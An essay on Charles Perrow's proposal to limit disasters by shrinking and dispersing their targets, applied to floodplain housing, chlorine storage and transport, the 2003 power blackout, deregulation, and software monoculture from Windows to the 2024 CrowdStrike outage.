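# Charles Perrow's target reduction: limiting disasters by breaking up what they can hit

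## Perrow's argument for smaller targets

Target reduction is a proposal for limiting disasters by making the things they strike smaller, more dispersed or less dangerous. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), a book about floods, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid and the Internet in the United States. He argued that a country cannot prevent every storm, accident and attack, but can decide how much is in their path. A leak from a small tank does less harm than a leak from a large one, and a flood does less harm in a small town than in a big city. Perrow wanted to change the cities and tanks themselves, while most disaster policy leaves them as they are and relies on levees, valves, guards and ambulances.

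Perrow came to the subject through the study of organisations, which he taught at Yale. A request for a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to his best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) restates the idea that a normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Small failures interact in a way that no designer expected and no operator can follow. The trouble then spreads because the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure passes quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* presents risk along two dimensions, from linear to complex interactions and from loose to tight coupling. Perrow concluded that a system that is complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe should perhaps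 not exist.

The 2007 argument assumes much less than that theory. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents. He blamed management, and said the utility at Fukushima had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Such ordinary failures are enough to justify target reduction, and he expected them everywhere. Kathleen Tierney, a disaster sociologist who reviewed the book for The American Prospect, sorts the failures he describes by who commits them. Workers and managers do their jobs badly, or cling to everyday rules in an emergency. Executives misjudge or neglect threats. Regulators fall under the influence of the industries they oversee. Much of this reflects a point Perrow had made for decades, that an organisation is a tool, which people inside and outside it can use for ends other than the official ones.

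His main example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the American government's disaster agency, which he says was a model agency in the mid-1990s. After the attacks of September 2001 the government moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security, cut its budget for natural disasters, took away its authority to coordinate emergency responses and staffed it with inexperienced political appointees. An abstract for a lecture he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated by Debbie Meinbresse of MIT, says such organisations are not up to the threats "and never will be". The history doesn't support so strong a claim, since by his own account FEMA was up to them for some years. It does support the weaker claim that competence does not last. That serves his argument nearly as well, because a chemical plant can outlive several administrations and its neighbours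 need protection under the worst of them.

Perrow accepts that the usual strategies are necessary and wants governments to pursue them vigorously, but he argues that each can achieve only so much. Emergency response depends on police, fire crews and voluntary agencies that lack money, and on officials who expect the public to panic. Decades of research have found that panic is rare, but the expectation leads officials to withhold information and to centralise decisions that people on the spot would make better. Damage limitation depends on building codes that governments often fail to enforce and on evacuation plans that nobody can carry out. Prevention, which includes alarms, sensors and border checks, is the most developed of these strategies, perhaps because it offers private firms the most profit. When all these strategies fail at once, the size of the target determines the size of the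 loss. Perrow therefore concludes in his final chapter that organisations will inevitably be inadequate, but that the failure to reduce the targets is avoidable. *Thinking about disaster* (2011), an essay on the book, quotes this passage at length.

### Three concentrations

Perrow traces American vulnerability to concentrations of energy, populations, and economic and political power. Energy means anything that can burn, explode, poison or drown: chemical stores, dry woodland, and dams, about which he admits little can be done. His concern about populations is with those gathered in risky places, especially beside the chemical stores. He mentions propane tanks in St. Louis that a flood nearly set off. His examples of concentrated power are the electricity industry, the producers of beef and milk, and Microsoft, whose Windows ran on most personal computers.

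Concentrated power differs from the other two because it harms people indirectly. Large firms obtain weaker rules, which allow hazardous material to build up, and this tends to happen where people live. Perrow therefore wants regulation to prevent economic power from concentrating in private hands, a task that safety engineers seldom mention.

He illustrates the mechanism with airlines. Deregulation began under President Carter and at first produced more airlines, more competition and lower fares. From the 1990s the number of carriers fell again because the government had lost interest in enforcing competition law. The remaining airlines routed their traffic through hubs, large airports where passengers from many small flights change to bigger aircraft. A computer breakdown or a false alarm at one hub can now paralyse air travel across sections of the country. He reckoned that a planned attack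 on Los Angeles airport in December 1999 would have disrupted far more traffic than it could have under the regulated system. Aircraft also became larger, so one crash could kill up to 550 passengers.

Perrow calls this a minor case, and it is slightly awkward for him because deregulation alone first spread the industry out. The harm followed when the government stopped resisting mergers, so the example is evidence against lax competition policy more than against free markets. It does show how a decision made for sound commercial reasons can increase how much a single fault will stop.

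### Networks and the price of dispersal

Perrow recommends replacing large integrated organisations with networks of smaller units. These networks are decentralised, with little destructive energy or economic power at any one point. The parts within each unit, or module, are closely connected, but the modules are only loosely connected to each other, so a failure in one tends to stay there. Engineers can also test or redesign one module without touching the rest. He thought the electric grid and the Internet already worked largely this way, but that consolidation among firms was making them less modular and decentralised.

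Perrow's historical model is the textile industry of the nineteenth century. The mills of New England were huge integrated companies that owned the towns around them and made cheap cloth with technology that did not change. Around Philadelphia, an industry of the same size consisted of small family firms, which changed hands often and quickly copied each other's inventions. When one firm ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Both industries prospered until the end of the century, then declined together under foreign competition and cheaper southern labour. The comparison is good evidence that a network of small firms can last, but weaker evidence about cost. Philadelphia's firms made better, more expensive cloth, so the comparison doesn't show whether small firms could have made cheap cloth at the New England price.

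Cost is the obvious difficulty, since large plants usually produce each unit more cheaply. Perrow's answers vary. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) he proposed splitting dangerous systems into units joined by monitored links "despite the inefficiency". By 2007 he expected that breaking up the electricity industry would "barely decrease efficiency". At MIT, according to a summary by MERLOT, an online library of teaching materials, he told defenders of big organisations that "Bigger is not safer" and that many smaller, interconnected facilities would be efficient enough. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011) he conceded that an integrated design is in many cases cheaper and faster to build than a modular one, because it needs fewer interfaces and duplicates fewer parts. These statements are consistent if dispersal is like insurance, a small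 regular expense that protects against a rare large loss. The expense will differ between industries, so there is no general answer to whether it is worth paying.

### Where size matters little

Perrow names hazards that target reduction will do little about. People are unlikely to stop settling in earthquake zones, and they cannot avoid tsunamis, volcanoes, asteroids or tornadoes. Epidemics reach small places as well as large ones. Terrorists with biological or radiological weapons could cause such wide devastation that the size of the target would not matter.

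These exceptions have different causes. Earthquakes kill fewer people where fewer live, but people will not move. An epidemic spreads from one target to the next, so dividing a population into smaller settlements gives little protection as long as people travel between them. Perrow set the whole group aside as rare, except for tornadoes, and turned to wind, water, fire and industrial accidents. Setting epidemics aside as rare seems harder to defend after Covid-19.

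He also ranked the threats, against the mood of Washington at the time. According to American Scientist (2008), he argued that Americans have most to fear from natural disasters, then from industrial ones, and least from terrorists. Lewis Branscomb, reviewing the book in *Risky business* (2007), agreed because natural and industrial disasters are much more likely, and most measures against them also reduce the harm from an attack. A town without a large chlorine store, for example, is safer from a derailment, a hurricane or a bomb. Perrow therefore wrote that he would still recommend every deconcentration in the book if the terrorist threat disappeared. His case has the advantage of not depending on estimates of what terrorists intend, which are very hard to check.

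### An illustration with nine stores

Suppose that one store holds 90 tons of a toxic chemical, about the load of a chlorine tank car, and has a 1% chance each year of releasing all of it. The alternative is nine stores of 10 tons each, far apart, each with its own 1% chance per year of releasing everything it holds. Harm is measured in arbitrary units.

| | One 90-ton store | Nine 10-ton stores |
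|---|---|---|
| Expected release per year | 0.9 tons | 0.9 tons |
| Chance of at least one release in a year | 1% | about 8.6% |
| Largest single release | 90 tons | 10 tons |
| Expected yearly harm, if harm grows with the square of the quantity | 81 | 9 |
| Expected yearly harm, if harm grows with the square root of the quantity | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The 8.6% is one minus the chance that all nine stores get through the year without an accident, or 1 − 0.99⁹. Splitting makes accidents more frequent, about one every eleven years instead of one a century, but the average tonnage released per year stays the same. Any benefit must come from how harm depends on the size of a release. Under the square rule, a 90-ton release does 8,100 units of harm and a 10-ton release does 100. With a 1% yearly chance of a release at each store, splitting cuts the expected harm per year from 81 units to 9.

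More generally, if harm grows as the quantity raised to a power *a*, splitting one store into *n* equal parts multiplies expected harm by *r* × *n*^(1−*a*), where each small store is *r* times as likely to fail as the large one was. If *r* is 1, splitting reduces expected harm when harm grows faster than size (*a* > 1) and leaves it unchanged when harm is proportional to size (*a* = 1). Splitting increases expected harm when harm grows more slowly than size (*a* < 1), as the last row of the table shows. Harm could grow this slowly if 10 tons were already enough to kill everyone within reach, so that the other 80 added little.

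The formula also shows how much more likely to fail the small stores can be before the gain from splitting vanishes. This matters because Perrow expects organisations of every size to fail, and nine small operators may well have less skill and money than one large one. Under the square rule, each small store could be up to nine times as likely to fail as the original. If *a* were only 1.2, the limit would be about one and a half times. It is safest to require that each site be no likelier to fail than the original, but the margin is wide when harm rises steeply with size.

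If the nine stores are independent, the probability that all of them fail in the same year is one in a billion billion. A shared fault, one cause that disables all of them at once, could bring that chance back to 1%. If the stores have separate neighbours and the harm at each place simply adds up, expected harm is 9 whether or not the stores fail together. But harm often depends on the total, because the same hospitals must treat all the victims, or the same customers lose their whole supply. If the square rule applies to the total released in a year, nine independent stores give an expected harm of about 9.7, while nine that always fail together give 81, the same as one undivided store.

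The usual example is Fukushima, where several reactors stood on one shoreline and a single tsunami could hit them all. Fortune China (2011) observed that clustered reactors could all lose outside power and have their emergency power flooded at the same time, which increased the danger sixfold. Dispersing them would have greatly reduced the earthquake and tsunami risk "at some small economic penalty".

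### Two objections to the form of the argument

Ben Wisner, a specialist in disaster risk, called the book a disappointment in *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (2007), his review for Times Higher Education. In 1984, Perrow had reached the startling conclusion that people should not build some systems at all. In the new book, Wisner wrote, "There is no more talk of abandoning complex and tightly coupled systems." Shrinking targets seemed to him a tamer idea that the corporate boards and officials who had ignored the earlier book could accept.

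This describes the book's emphasis fairly but misstates Perrow's views. His *Charles Perrow CV* records work for opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1986 and of Seabrook in 1989. According to a review reproduced on the trade site Control Global, even the 2007 book advocates closing nuclear plants near major urban areas. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist", and a year later he said that existing nuclear plants, which nobody could modularise or decentralise, should be abandoned. Those last two statements followed Fukushima, so they cannot prove what he meant in 2007. But they fit his earlier reasoning, because a dangerous system that cannot be broken into smaller parts can only be reduced by closing it.

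Wisner also complained that Perrow never explains why economic and political power concentrates in the first place. The 2007 book does say little about this. Perrow's 2012 essay begins to explain it with some of the missing history, such as Massachusetts laws that favoured the accumulation of capital and mergers that reduced hundreds of railway companies to four large ones by 1910.

Paul Stockton, a security scholar at Stanford, was much warmer. His review, also titled *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), calls the book important and its proposals potentially valuable. But he found that it takes "a bit of digging" to work out what target shrinkage means, since a number of the recommendations are "only loosely related to target size". Perrow thought public financing of election campaigns was probably the most important reform of all, but it would not itself move people off floodplains or empty storage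 tanks.

The reply to the charge of irrelevance is that if firms use political donations to keep the rules weak, and weak rules let the hazards grow, then limiting donations can help limit the hazards. This does not answer Stockton's point about definition. Unlike tons or residents, the "size" of a corporation's power has no agreed unit, and the nine-store arithmetic does not apply to it. American Scientist similarly objected that Perrow never defines vulnerability. His usage mostly fits a plain meaning, how much would be lost if a given event happened. In that sense, breaking up a company lowers vulnerability only if it also reduces what a flood, a leak or a software fault can destroy, and Perrow has to show this separately for each industry.

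## Floodplains and chlorine: moving people and shrinking stores

Floods and toxic gas are good tests of target reduction because people, houses and tons of gas are easy to count. Perrow wants fewer people living on floodplains. He also wants less chlorine stored in any one place, and preferably a safer chemical used instead.

### Homes on the floodplain

New Orleans had about 450,000 people before Hurricane Katrina flooded it in 2005. Perrow says it could have been a third of that size, about 150,000, and "much easier to defend and evacuate", though he doesn't derive the fraction. Evacuation would take about a third as many buses, but the levee would shrink by less. If the city kept its shape and gave up two thirds of its land, the levee around it would still be about 58% as long, because a perimeter changes with the square root of the area. Each resident would then have about 1.7 times as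 much levee to pay for. The smaller city would still be safer in the way that matters most to Perrow, because a broken levee would endanger far fewer people.

Perrow says that growing prosperity and a lull in extreme weather drew Americans to the waterfront, and that three policies encouraged them. The first is subsidised flood insurance. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a $200,000 loss, fair insurance costs about $2,000 a year, and an owner who pays $1,000 leaves the rest to the taxpayer. The second is federal reconstruction money, which pays for much of the damage after a flood, so a town that allowed the building bears little of the cost. The third is local growth policy, which favours building because new houses bring in property tax every year and floods are rare.

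After the Mississippi flood of 1993, the federal government tried to move people off the floodplain through buyouts, in which public money pays willing owners for flood-prone properties and the land then stays open. Perrow reports in his second chapter that the government bought out 7,700 properties for $56.3 million. He also cites the geologist Nicholas Pinter as reporting that by 2005 builders had put 28,000 new homes on land the flood had covered.

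The buyout figures work out to about $7,300 a property, which would hardly have bought a house even then, so the sum probably covers only part of the cost. FEMA officials gave a higher count, nearly 12,000 properties in nine states, in Insurance Journal's *Midwest’s Flood-prone Communities Consider Government Buyouts* (2008). By either count, builders added more than twice as many homes as the government removed. Better levees may protect some of the new homes. That would make floods rarer, but the loss would be just as large when a levee failed.

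Buyouts do reduce damage where they happen. FEMA studied 13 communities on the Mississippi that flooded in 1993 and again in 2008. Governments had bought 3,146 properties there after the 1993 flood. Residents of those properties had received $33.2 million in individual aid after that flood, about $10,500 per property. The 2008 flood would have reached 1,623 of the properties, but the families who had left them needed no individual aid. Although FEMA was assessing its own programme, it would be hard to exaggerate a count of flooded empty lots.

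The programme is far too small to keep up with construction. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties*, analysed more than 40,000 buyouts and concluded that retreat so far is small compared with what climate change may require. E&E News' *U.S. government buys fewer flooded homes as risks rise* reports 43,000 purchases since the late 1980s. CleanTechnica (2025) cites an analysis that found 844,000 homes built on American floodplains between 2001 and 2019, nearly twenty for each property bought, although the purchases cover a longer period.

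Towns have good reason to prefer building to buyouts, because they lose taxpayers when houses are bought out and FEMA covers only three quarters of the price. Federal money also became less certain in April 2025, when FEMA announced the end of Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, a grant programme that could pay for buyouts. A group of states sued to restore it. Ending subsidies for new houses on floodplains would be cheaper than buying the houses later. Perrow's account of the incentives is more useful here than his figure for New Orleans.

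The reviewer for American Scientist rejected the whole approach, arguing that lower density will only "transfer the risks and vulnerabilities geographically, economically or temporally" because it ignores the forces that put people and industry in dangerous places. That charge is partly unfair, since Perrow addresses two of those forces, subsidised insurance and local growth policy. But relocation can move risk. A family that sells a house beside the Mississippi may buy another on a different floodplain, or in a forest prone to fire. FEMA's count covers the old addresses, so the net gain could be smaller than it suggests. Still, the total risk can fall, because a family that moves to higher ground in the same county escapes the flood risk without passing it to anyone else.

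### What a chlorine tank car can do

Water treatment plants use chlorine to kill germs, and railways deliver it as a pressurised liquid in tank cars that hold 90 tons. It boils at −29°F, so it escapes from a puncture as a gas that can destroy the lungs. Perrow calls these cars weapons of mass destruction that already travel through American cities. He writes that a release from one "would endanger up to seven million people".

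He gives no source beside that number, but it looks like the kind of worst-case estimate that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires from sites with large amounts of toxic chemicals. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000) sets out the method in guidance for warehouses. The operator assumes that the contents of the largest single vessel on the site escape at ground level in a wind of about three miles an hour, regardless of how likely such an accident is. The operator cannot count on sprinklers or remotely operated valves to limit the release. The next step is to work out how far the gas can travel before it is thin enough for nearly everyone to breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm. Finally, as EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?* explains, the operator draws a circle around the site and counts everyone who lives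 inside it.

The result is the number of people who could be in danger, which is much larger than the number one release could reach. The wind would carry a cloud over only part of the circle, and many people in its path would survive. According to testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, 123 chemical plants had worst-case zones of more than a million people in 2003. Officials at the EPA and the Department of Homeland Security thought these scenarios overstated the consequences, although some attacks could do worse. GAO's *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007) also cites a 2004 White House estimate that an attack on one chlorine rail car in a city could kill up to 17,500 people, or one for every 400 of Perrow's seven million.

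An actual chlorine release happened on 6 January 2005 in Graniteville, a small town in South Carolina. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American rail accidents, describes it in *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192 With Standing Norfolk Southern Local*. The crew of a local train had left a switch set for an industrial siding. At about 2:39 in the morning, a freight train turned into the siding at 47 miles an hour and hit the local train, which was parked there. The crash punctured one of three chlorine cars. Nine people died from breathing the gas, and about 554 went to hospitals, which admitted 75 of them. About 5,400 people within a mile of the crash had to leave their homes for several days.

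The Graniteville accident killed nine people, far fewer than 17,500, but Graniteville was not a city. The accident is better evidence about prevention. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2005), the NTSB doubted that new rules for train crews would be enough. One railway had recently required crews to report switch positions, yet it had a similar accident in California two days after Graniteville. A similar rule at another railway did not prevent a fatal collision in Texas that September. The investigators also could not blame a weak tank, because the punctured car was among the strongest in service.

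A tank car can also fail without a train crash. NTSB's *Rupture of a DOT-105 Rail Tank Car and Subsequent Chlorine Release* (2019) describes a car in West Virginia that cracked in 2016, shortly after workers filled it. All 178,400 pounds of chlorine, about 89 tons, escaped within two and a half hours.

### Four ways to reduce the danger

A plant can shrink its chemical stores by keeping fewer full tank cars on site. On 11 September 2001, the Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington had six 90-ton cars of chlorine and sulphur dioxide, four miles from the Capitol. Keeping only one would have limited what a bomb or a flood could release. It would not have changed the official worst case, because the EPA's method counts only the largest vessel. The plant would also have needed the same amount of chlorine each year, and the other cars might have waited on a siding nearby.

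**Smaller shipments.** Nine 10-ton loads can replace one 90-ton car, but they require nine trips. As with the nine stores, whether this reduces total harm depends on how steeply harm rises with the size of a release.

The EPA's warehouse guidance gives a worst-case distance of 0.2 miles for a 550-pound drum of epichlorohydrin, a toxic liquid, and 0.1 miles for a 100-pound pail. The drum holds five and a half times as much but endangers only about four times the area. The distances are rough and apply to another chemical, so they are only weak evidence about chlorine. But if chlorine behaves the same way and people live evenly across the land, smaller loads could slightly increase the expected number of people exposed. Any benefit would then have to come from other factors, such as a strip of empty land that might contain a small cloud but not a large one, or a hospital that might cope with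 fifty patients but not five thousand.

Accident records do not show how much of the harm from a chlorine release depends on its size and how much on its location. *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes two other releases from rail cars. In Missouri in 2002, about 16,900 pounds escaped while workers were unloading a car, and 67 people were injured but nobody died. In Texas in 2004, a punctured car lost about 90,000 pounds, and the gas killed two elderly residents. At least two thirds of the Texas chlorine reacted with another chemical at the scene, which presumably saved lives. Graniteville was worse than either, but the three places were too different to separate the two effects.

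Perrow also wants trains with toxic cargo to avoid large cities, so that the same load passes fewer people. Washington, D.C., tried this with a temporary ban on hazardous rail shipments. In March 2005 the Bush administration asked a federal court to strike the ban down, according to the campaign group Beyond Pesticides. The railways considered the ban unnecessary.

The American Scientist objection applies most directly to rerouting, because the chlorine still passes someone's home. If a detour of the same length passes a tenth as many people on equally safe track, it reduces the expected number exposed by nine tenths. But the detour may be longer, and its track may be less safe. The line through Graniteville had no signals to warn a driver about a wrongly set switch, and the NTSB wanted trains on such lines to run slowly enough to stop in time. A city could make its own residents safer by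 sending chlorine through towns like Graniteville, whose residents would bear a risk they did not choose.

**Substitution.** Blue Plains replaced chlorine gas with liquid bleach, which stays liquid if it spills. George Hawkins, who ran the city's water authority, described the change to a congressional subcommittee in *Preventing Chemical Terrorism*. The plant had already planned to switch, and after the attacks of September 2001 it installed a temporary system and removed the chlorine tank cars within 60 days. The permanent system was ready by October 2003. The conversion cost $16.4 million, and yearly chemical costs rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million. Hawkins said the change removed the threat to 1.7 million people nearby. The conversion cost about $10 for each of them, plus about 70 cents a year in added chemical costs. The plant also saved some money because bleach requires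 less staff training and the plant no longer had to pay police to guard the gas around the clock.

Switching to bleach also requires more deliveries. Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine* explains that bleach is only about 14% chlorine. Replacing one 90-ton rail car of chlorine therefore takes roughly 640 tons of bleach. The extra trips cause ordinary traffic accidents, which can hurt people on the road but cannot send a poisonous cloud across a city. GAO found that a Maryland plant planned to spend $4 million on ultraviolet light, partly to avoid additional deliveries. A Virginia plant of similar size had converted to bleach for about $1.2 million.

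Substitution can still move some of the danger elsewhere. Many bleach manufacturers receive chlorine in 90-ton rail cars, so a water plant that buys bleach may be shifting the risk to people who live near its supplier. Hawkins told Congress that there was no longer any risk to the public, but his evidence covered only the people around Blue Plains. A plant can avoid this problem by making bleach on site from salt, water and electricity, or by using ultraviolet light, which needs no chemicals but may not work well in cloudy water. Either method removes the tank cars from the whole supply chain.

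Many plants switched without being ordered to. A 2007 survey by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, found that about 25 water plants had given up chlorine deliveries by rail since 1999. Another 37 still received them, endangering more than 25 million people nearby. Hawkins cited the general trend as a reason to leave the choice to local utilities. But the plants that switch first are probably those that find it cheapest or most urgent, so their example is weak evidence of what the remaining plants will do.

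### Federal plans and chemical security law

The federal government mostly tried to guard the chlorine. Stockton compared Perrow's proposals with the freight rail plan that the Department of Homeland Security issued in May 2007. Officials acknowledged that an accident or attack involving a chemical car could be devastating. They proposed secure storage areas, faster movement of toxic cargo and fewer unattended cars, but did not propose smaller loads or routes away from major cities. Stockton noted that the department's measures would cost less in the near term and disrupt the railways less than Perrow's. They might well deter an attacker, but they would not reduce the amount of chemical a car could release if it derailed in a town.

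Congress had passed a chemical security law the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), it gave the department three years of authority over high-risk chemical sites and exempted water and wastewater plants. The law therefore did not cover places like Blue Plains. It also barred the department from rejecting a site's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so officials could demand adequate protection for a chlorine store but could not order the owner to replace the chlorine.

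States with many chemical plants, such as New Jersey, wanted to set stricter rules, and the department claimed the power to override them. In the summer of 2007 both houses of Congress voted to take that power away, despite opposition from the Bush administration and the chemical industry. Stockton suggested that Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey won by presenting the issue as national security, but wanted more research before accepting this explanation. The votes are some evidence against Perrow's view that industry money would block such laws until the country reformed its elections.

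That December, Congress allowed states to adopt stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal law. It extended the federal programme several times, but let the programme's authority expire in July 2023. The EPA's requirement to plan for a worst-case release did not expire, because it rests on a separate law, the Clean Air Act.

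## The power grid and shared software: breaking up corporate control

Escaped chlorine harms people nearby, but an electrical fault or bad software can spread through a network and harm people hundreds of miles away. Perrow applied target reduction to these networks too. He mainly wanted to reduce the power of the firms that run them, because he expected a network of many independent firms to be more reliable and secure than one controlled by a few large ones.

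### The blackout of August 2003

Power lines heat up as they carry more current, which makes them stretch and sag. If a line sags into a tree, it short-circuits and automatic equipment disconnects it. Its current immediately shifts to other lines, which heat up and sag in turn. Operators who notice early enough can stop this by changing which power stations run or cutting off some customers.

On 14 August 2003, a software bug silenced the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and the operators did not notice that power lines were failing. The bug helped turn a manageable local failure into a regional one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How complexity science can help keep the lights on*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the official account. Between 3:05 and 3:41 in the afternoon, three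 of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched trees that the company had not cut back. Smaller lines nearby then failed under the extra load. Soon after 4:05 another large line disconnected, and the failures spread through New York and Ontario within about seven minutes.

The investigators estimated in their interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), that the outage affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some Americans had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

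The task force blamed poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition that afternoon, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate support from the regional coordinator. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's own standards body, agreed in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that all of this was preventable. Perrow expects ordinary organisational failures like these everywhere. None of them requires a large company, although Wisner linked the blackout to the concentration of electricity in a few corporations.

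In one respect the industry was too dispersed. It had about 140 control centres, most of which did not receive direct readings from every line they needed to watch, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Electrical Blackouts*. Perrow calls a system decentralised if its members have coordinating bodies and reasons to cooperate, and fragmented if they have neither. The grid had coordinating bodies in 2003, but they did not work well enough to contain a failure that crossed company borders.

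### Did deregulation make blackouts worse?

Until the 1990s, most American utilities were local monopolies with regulated profits. They connected their lines mainly to help each other in emergencies. A 1992 federal law began to open those lines to competing sellers, and power started to travel much further. Lerner (2014), in *What's wrong with the electric grid?*, recalls that John Casazza, a former utility executive, warned in 1998 that deregulation would increase the risk of blackouts.

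Perrow drew heavily on both men. He argued that long-distance trading put steady loads on lines built for occasional use, while nobody had much reason to add new lines. Generating companies also lost the incentive to supply reactive power, which keeps voltages steady but reduces the amount of electricity they can sell. Meanwhile the industry consolidated, with the ten largest investor-owned utilities' share of all investor-owned generating capacity rising from 36% in 1992 to 54% by the end of 2000.

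Traders could also exploit the network. On 24 May 1999 an Enron trader scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a Californian path that could carry only 15 megawatts. The false congestion raised the price of electricity by 70% that afternoon. Enron made $10 million and later paid a fine of $25,000. This is strong evidence that the new market needed policing, but weaker evidence for breaking up companies, because a law with serious penalties for manipulation would address the same abuse.

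The 2003 blackout does not fit the trading explanation well. The first of the three Ohio lines was carrying less than half its rated load when it hit a tree, so trading had not overloaded it. Critics of deregulation replied that competition had led utilities to cut maintenance and staff, which could explain why the trees were overgrown. But the Northeast had also suffered a huge blackout in 1965, long before deregulation, because of a wrongly set relay.

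Perrow's statistical evidence is a count of major outages, which rose from 41 in the first half of the 1990s to 58 in the second half. The average number of customers affected rose from 355,000 to 410,000. If the underlying rate of outages had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 17 outages about one time in ten. That calculation assumes outages are independent, but storms often cause several together, which makes a chance difference of that size more likely.

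The average size is even less reliable. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) found in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* that a blackout of twice a given size is roughly half as common. Very large blackouts are therefore frequent enough to dominate any average, and they advise against using it. A single blackout affecting about 3.5 million customers would account for the whole increase in Perrow's figures, and the second half of the decade included a failure across eleven states.

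Over a longer period, large blackouts did not become rarer. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, studied events from 1984 to 2006 that cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand or 50,000 customers. They adjusted for growth in demand, since a 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 was equivalent to one of 498 megawatts in 2000. The frequency of large blackouts held fairly constant at about 12 a year, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008).

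A steady rate gives Perrow little support, but it doesn't show that deregulation was harmless either. The study was not designed to isolate the effect of deregulation, and the records are missing for March to November 1998, in the middle of the period he thought had worsened. Perrow conceded that it would take two or three decades to judge.

*U.S. Power Resilience for 2002–2019* (2021) suggests that mergers helped by giving utilities better access to repair crews. It compares two bad years, 2008 and 2017, and finds that outages jumped less in 2017. But the number of companies had fallen by less than 5% since 2002, which seems too little to explain the difference, and two years are a poor sample.

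The better argument for Perrow is about the size of blackouts. Carreras and colleagues estimated that in the western grid, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry more total risk than medium ones, because cost rises with size faster than frequency falls. Hines and colleagues calculated that North America should expect a blackout of 186,000 megawatts, three times the size of the one in 2003, about once a century. Limiting how far a failure can spread is therefore worthwhile, whoever owns the lines.

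### Texas and the value of strong links

The simplest way to limit the spread would be to split up the grid. Texas already has its own grid, with few connections to the two that serve the rest of the country. In February 2021 extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies across the state. Julie Cohn, a historian of the electric grid, notes that efforts to prevent a cascading failure left millions of Texans without electricity for days. At worst, operators cut about 20,000 megawatts of demand, while the links to neighbouring grids could bring in only about 1,200.

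The same cold reached all of Texas's hundreds of separate generators, so their number gave little protection. A larger grid spans areas with different weather, so it is more likely to have spare power somewhere. Splitting it protects each piece from failures in the others, but makes it harder for a piece to get power from elsewhere when its own generators fail.

Texas is a good argument against isolation, but it only partly counts against Perrow, who wanted utilities to keep their links for emergencies and restrict steady long-distance trade. Such links are hard to pay for, because a strong line that stands idle for most of the year costs nearly as much as a busy one, and trade gives companies a reason to build it. Perrow answered that the industry should treat transmission as a common resource and price it at about cost, and that regulators should enforce this.

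### Windows as a single target

Perrow found the same danger in software. By his figures, Microsoft supplied the operating systems of 90 to 95% of the computers on the Internet. In 2003 a group of engineers criticised this as a monoculture, meaning that most users relied on one product and shared its faults. They compared using a variety of systems to planting several varieties of corn, so that one blight cannot destroy the whole crop.

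The arithmetic is similar to that of the nine chemical stores. Suppose each operating system has a 1% chance every year of a fault that disables every machine using it. If everyone uses one system, their computers are a single target, even on different continents, and there is a 1% chance each year of losing them all. If users divide equally among six systems with independent faults, as Perrow proposed, the chance of some failure rises to about 6%, but each failure disables only a sixth of the machines. The expected number of lost machines is the same. Splitting users up helps society if the hospitals and banks that still work can cover for those that do not.

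In January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked a Microsoft database program and disabled a safety monitoring system at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, while the reactor was shut down. Perrow adds that it disrupted 13,000 cash machines and took most South Korean Internet users offline. Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier but had not installed it throughout its own network.

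Perrow blamed Microsoft's design as well as its market share. Microsoft built extra features, such as its web browser, tightly into Windows, which made competing products harder to use and let an intruder who broke into one feature reach the rest. A large company can avoid such tight integration. Perrow cites research by Alan MacCormack and colleagues showing that a single team rewrote the Mozilla browser and made it more modular than Linux, which volunteers around the world had built.

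Breaking up Microsoft might not have produced much variety either. A group of economists proposed creating three competing Windows companies, and Perrow liked the idea. But all three would have started with the same code and the same faults, and their customers would have wanted them to stay compatible. It might have taken years for their versions of Windows to differ enough to be independent targets.

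Variety also helps less against theft than against disruption. Perrow suggested that a nuclear plant could use three operating systems so it could keep working if one failed. But a thief who wants the plant's documents needs only one way in, and three systems give him three sets of faults to try. Perrow later wrote that he could not prove his claim about faulty software, and that Microsoft was catching up with its rivals. In a 2008 hacking contest, hackers broke into an Apple system in two minutes, while Microsoft's Vista lasted a day and nobody broke into the Linux system.

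### CrowdStrike and staged updates

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a company that protects business computers from attack, sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed the Windows machines receiving it. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a crashed machine could not download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the bad file, and it took about ten days to restore nearly all of them.

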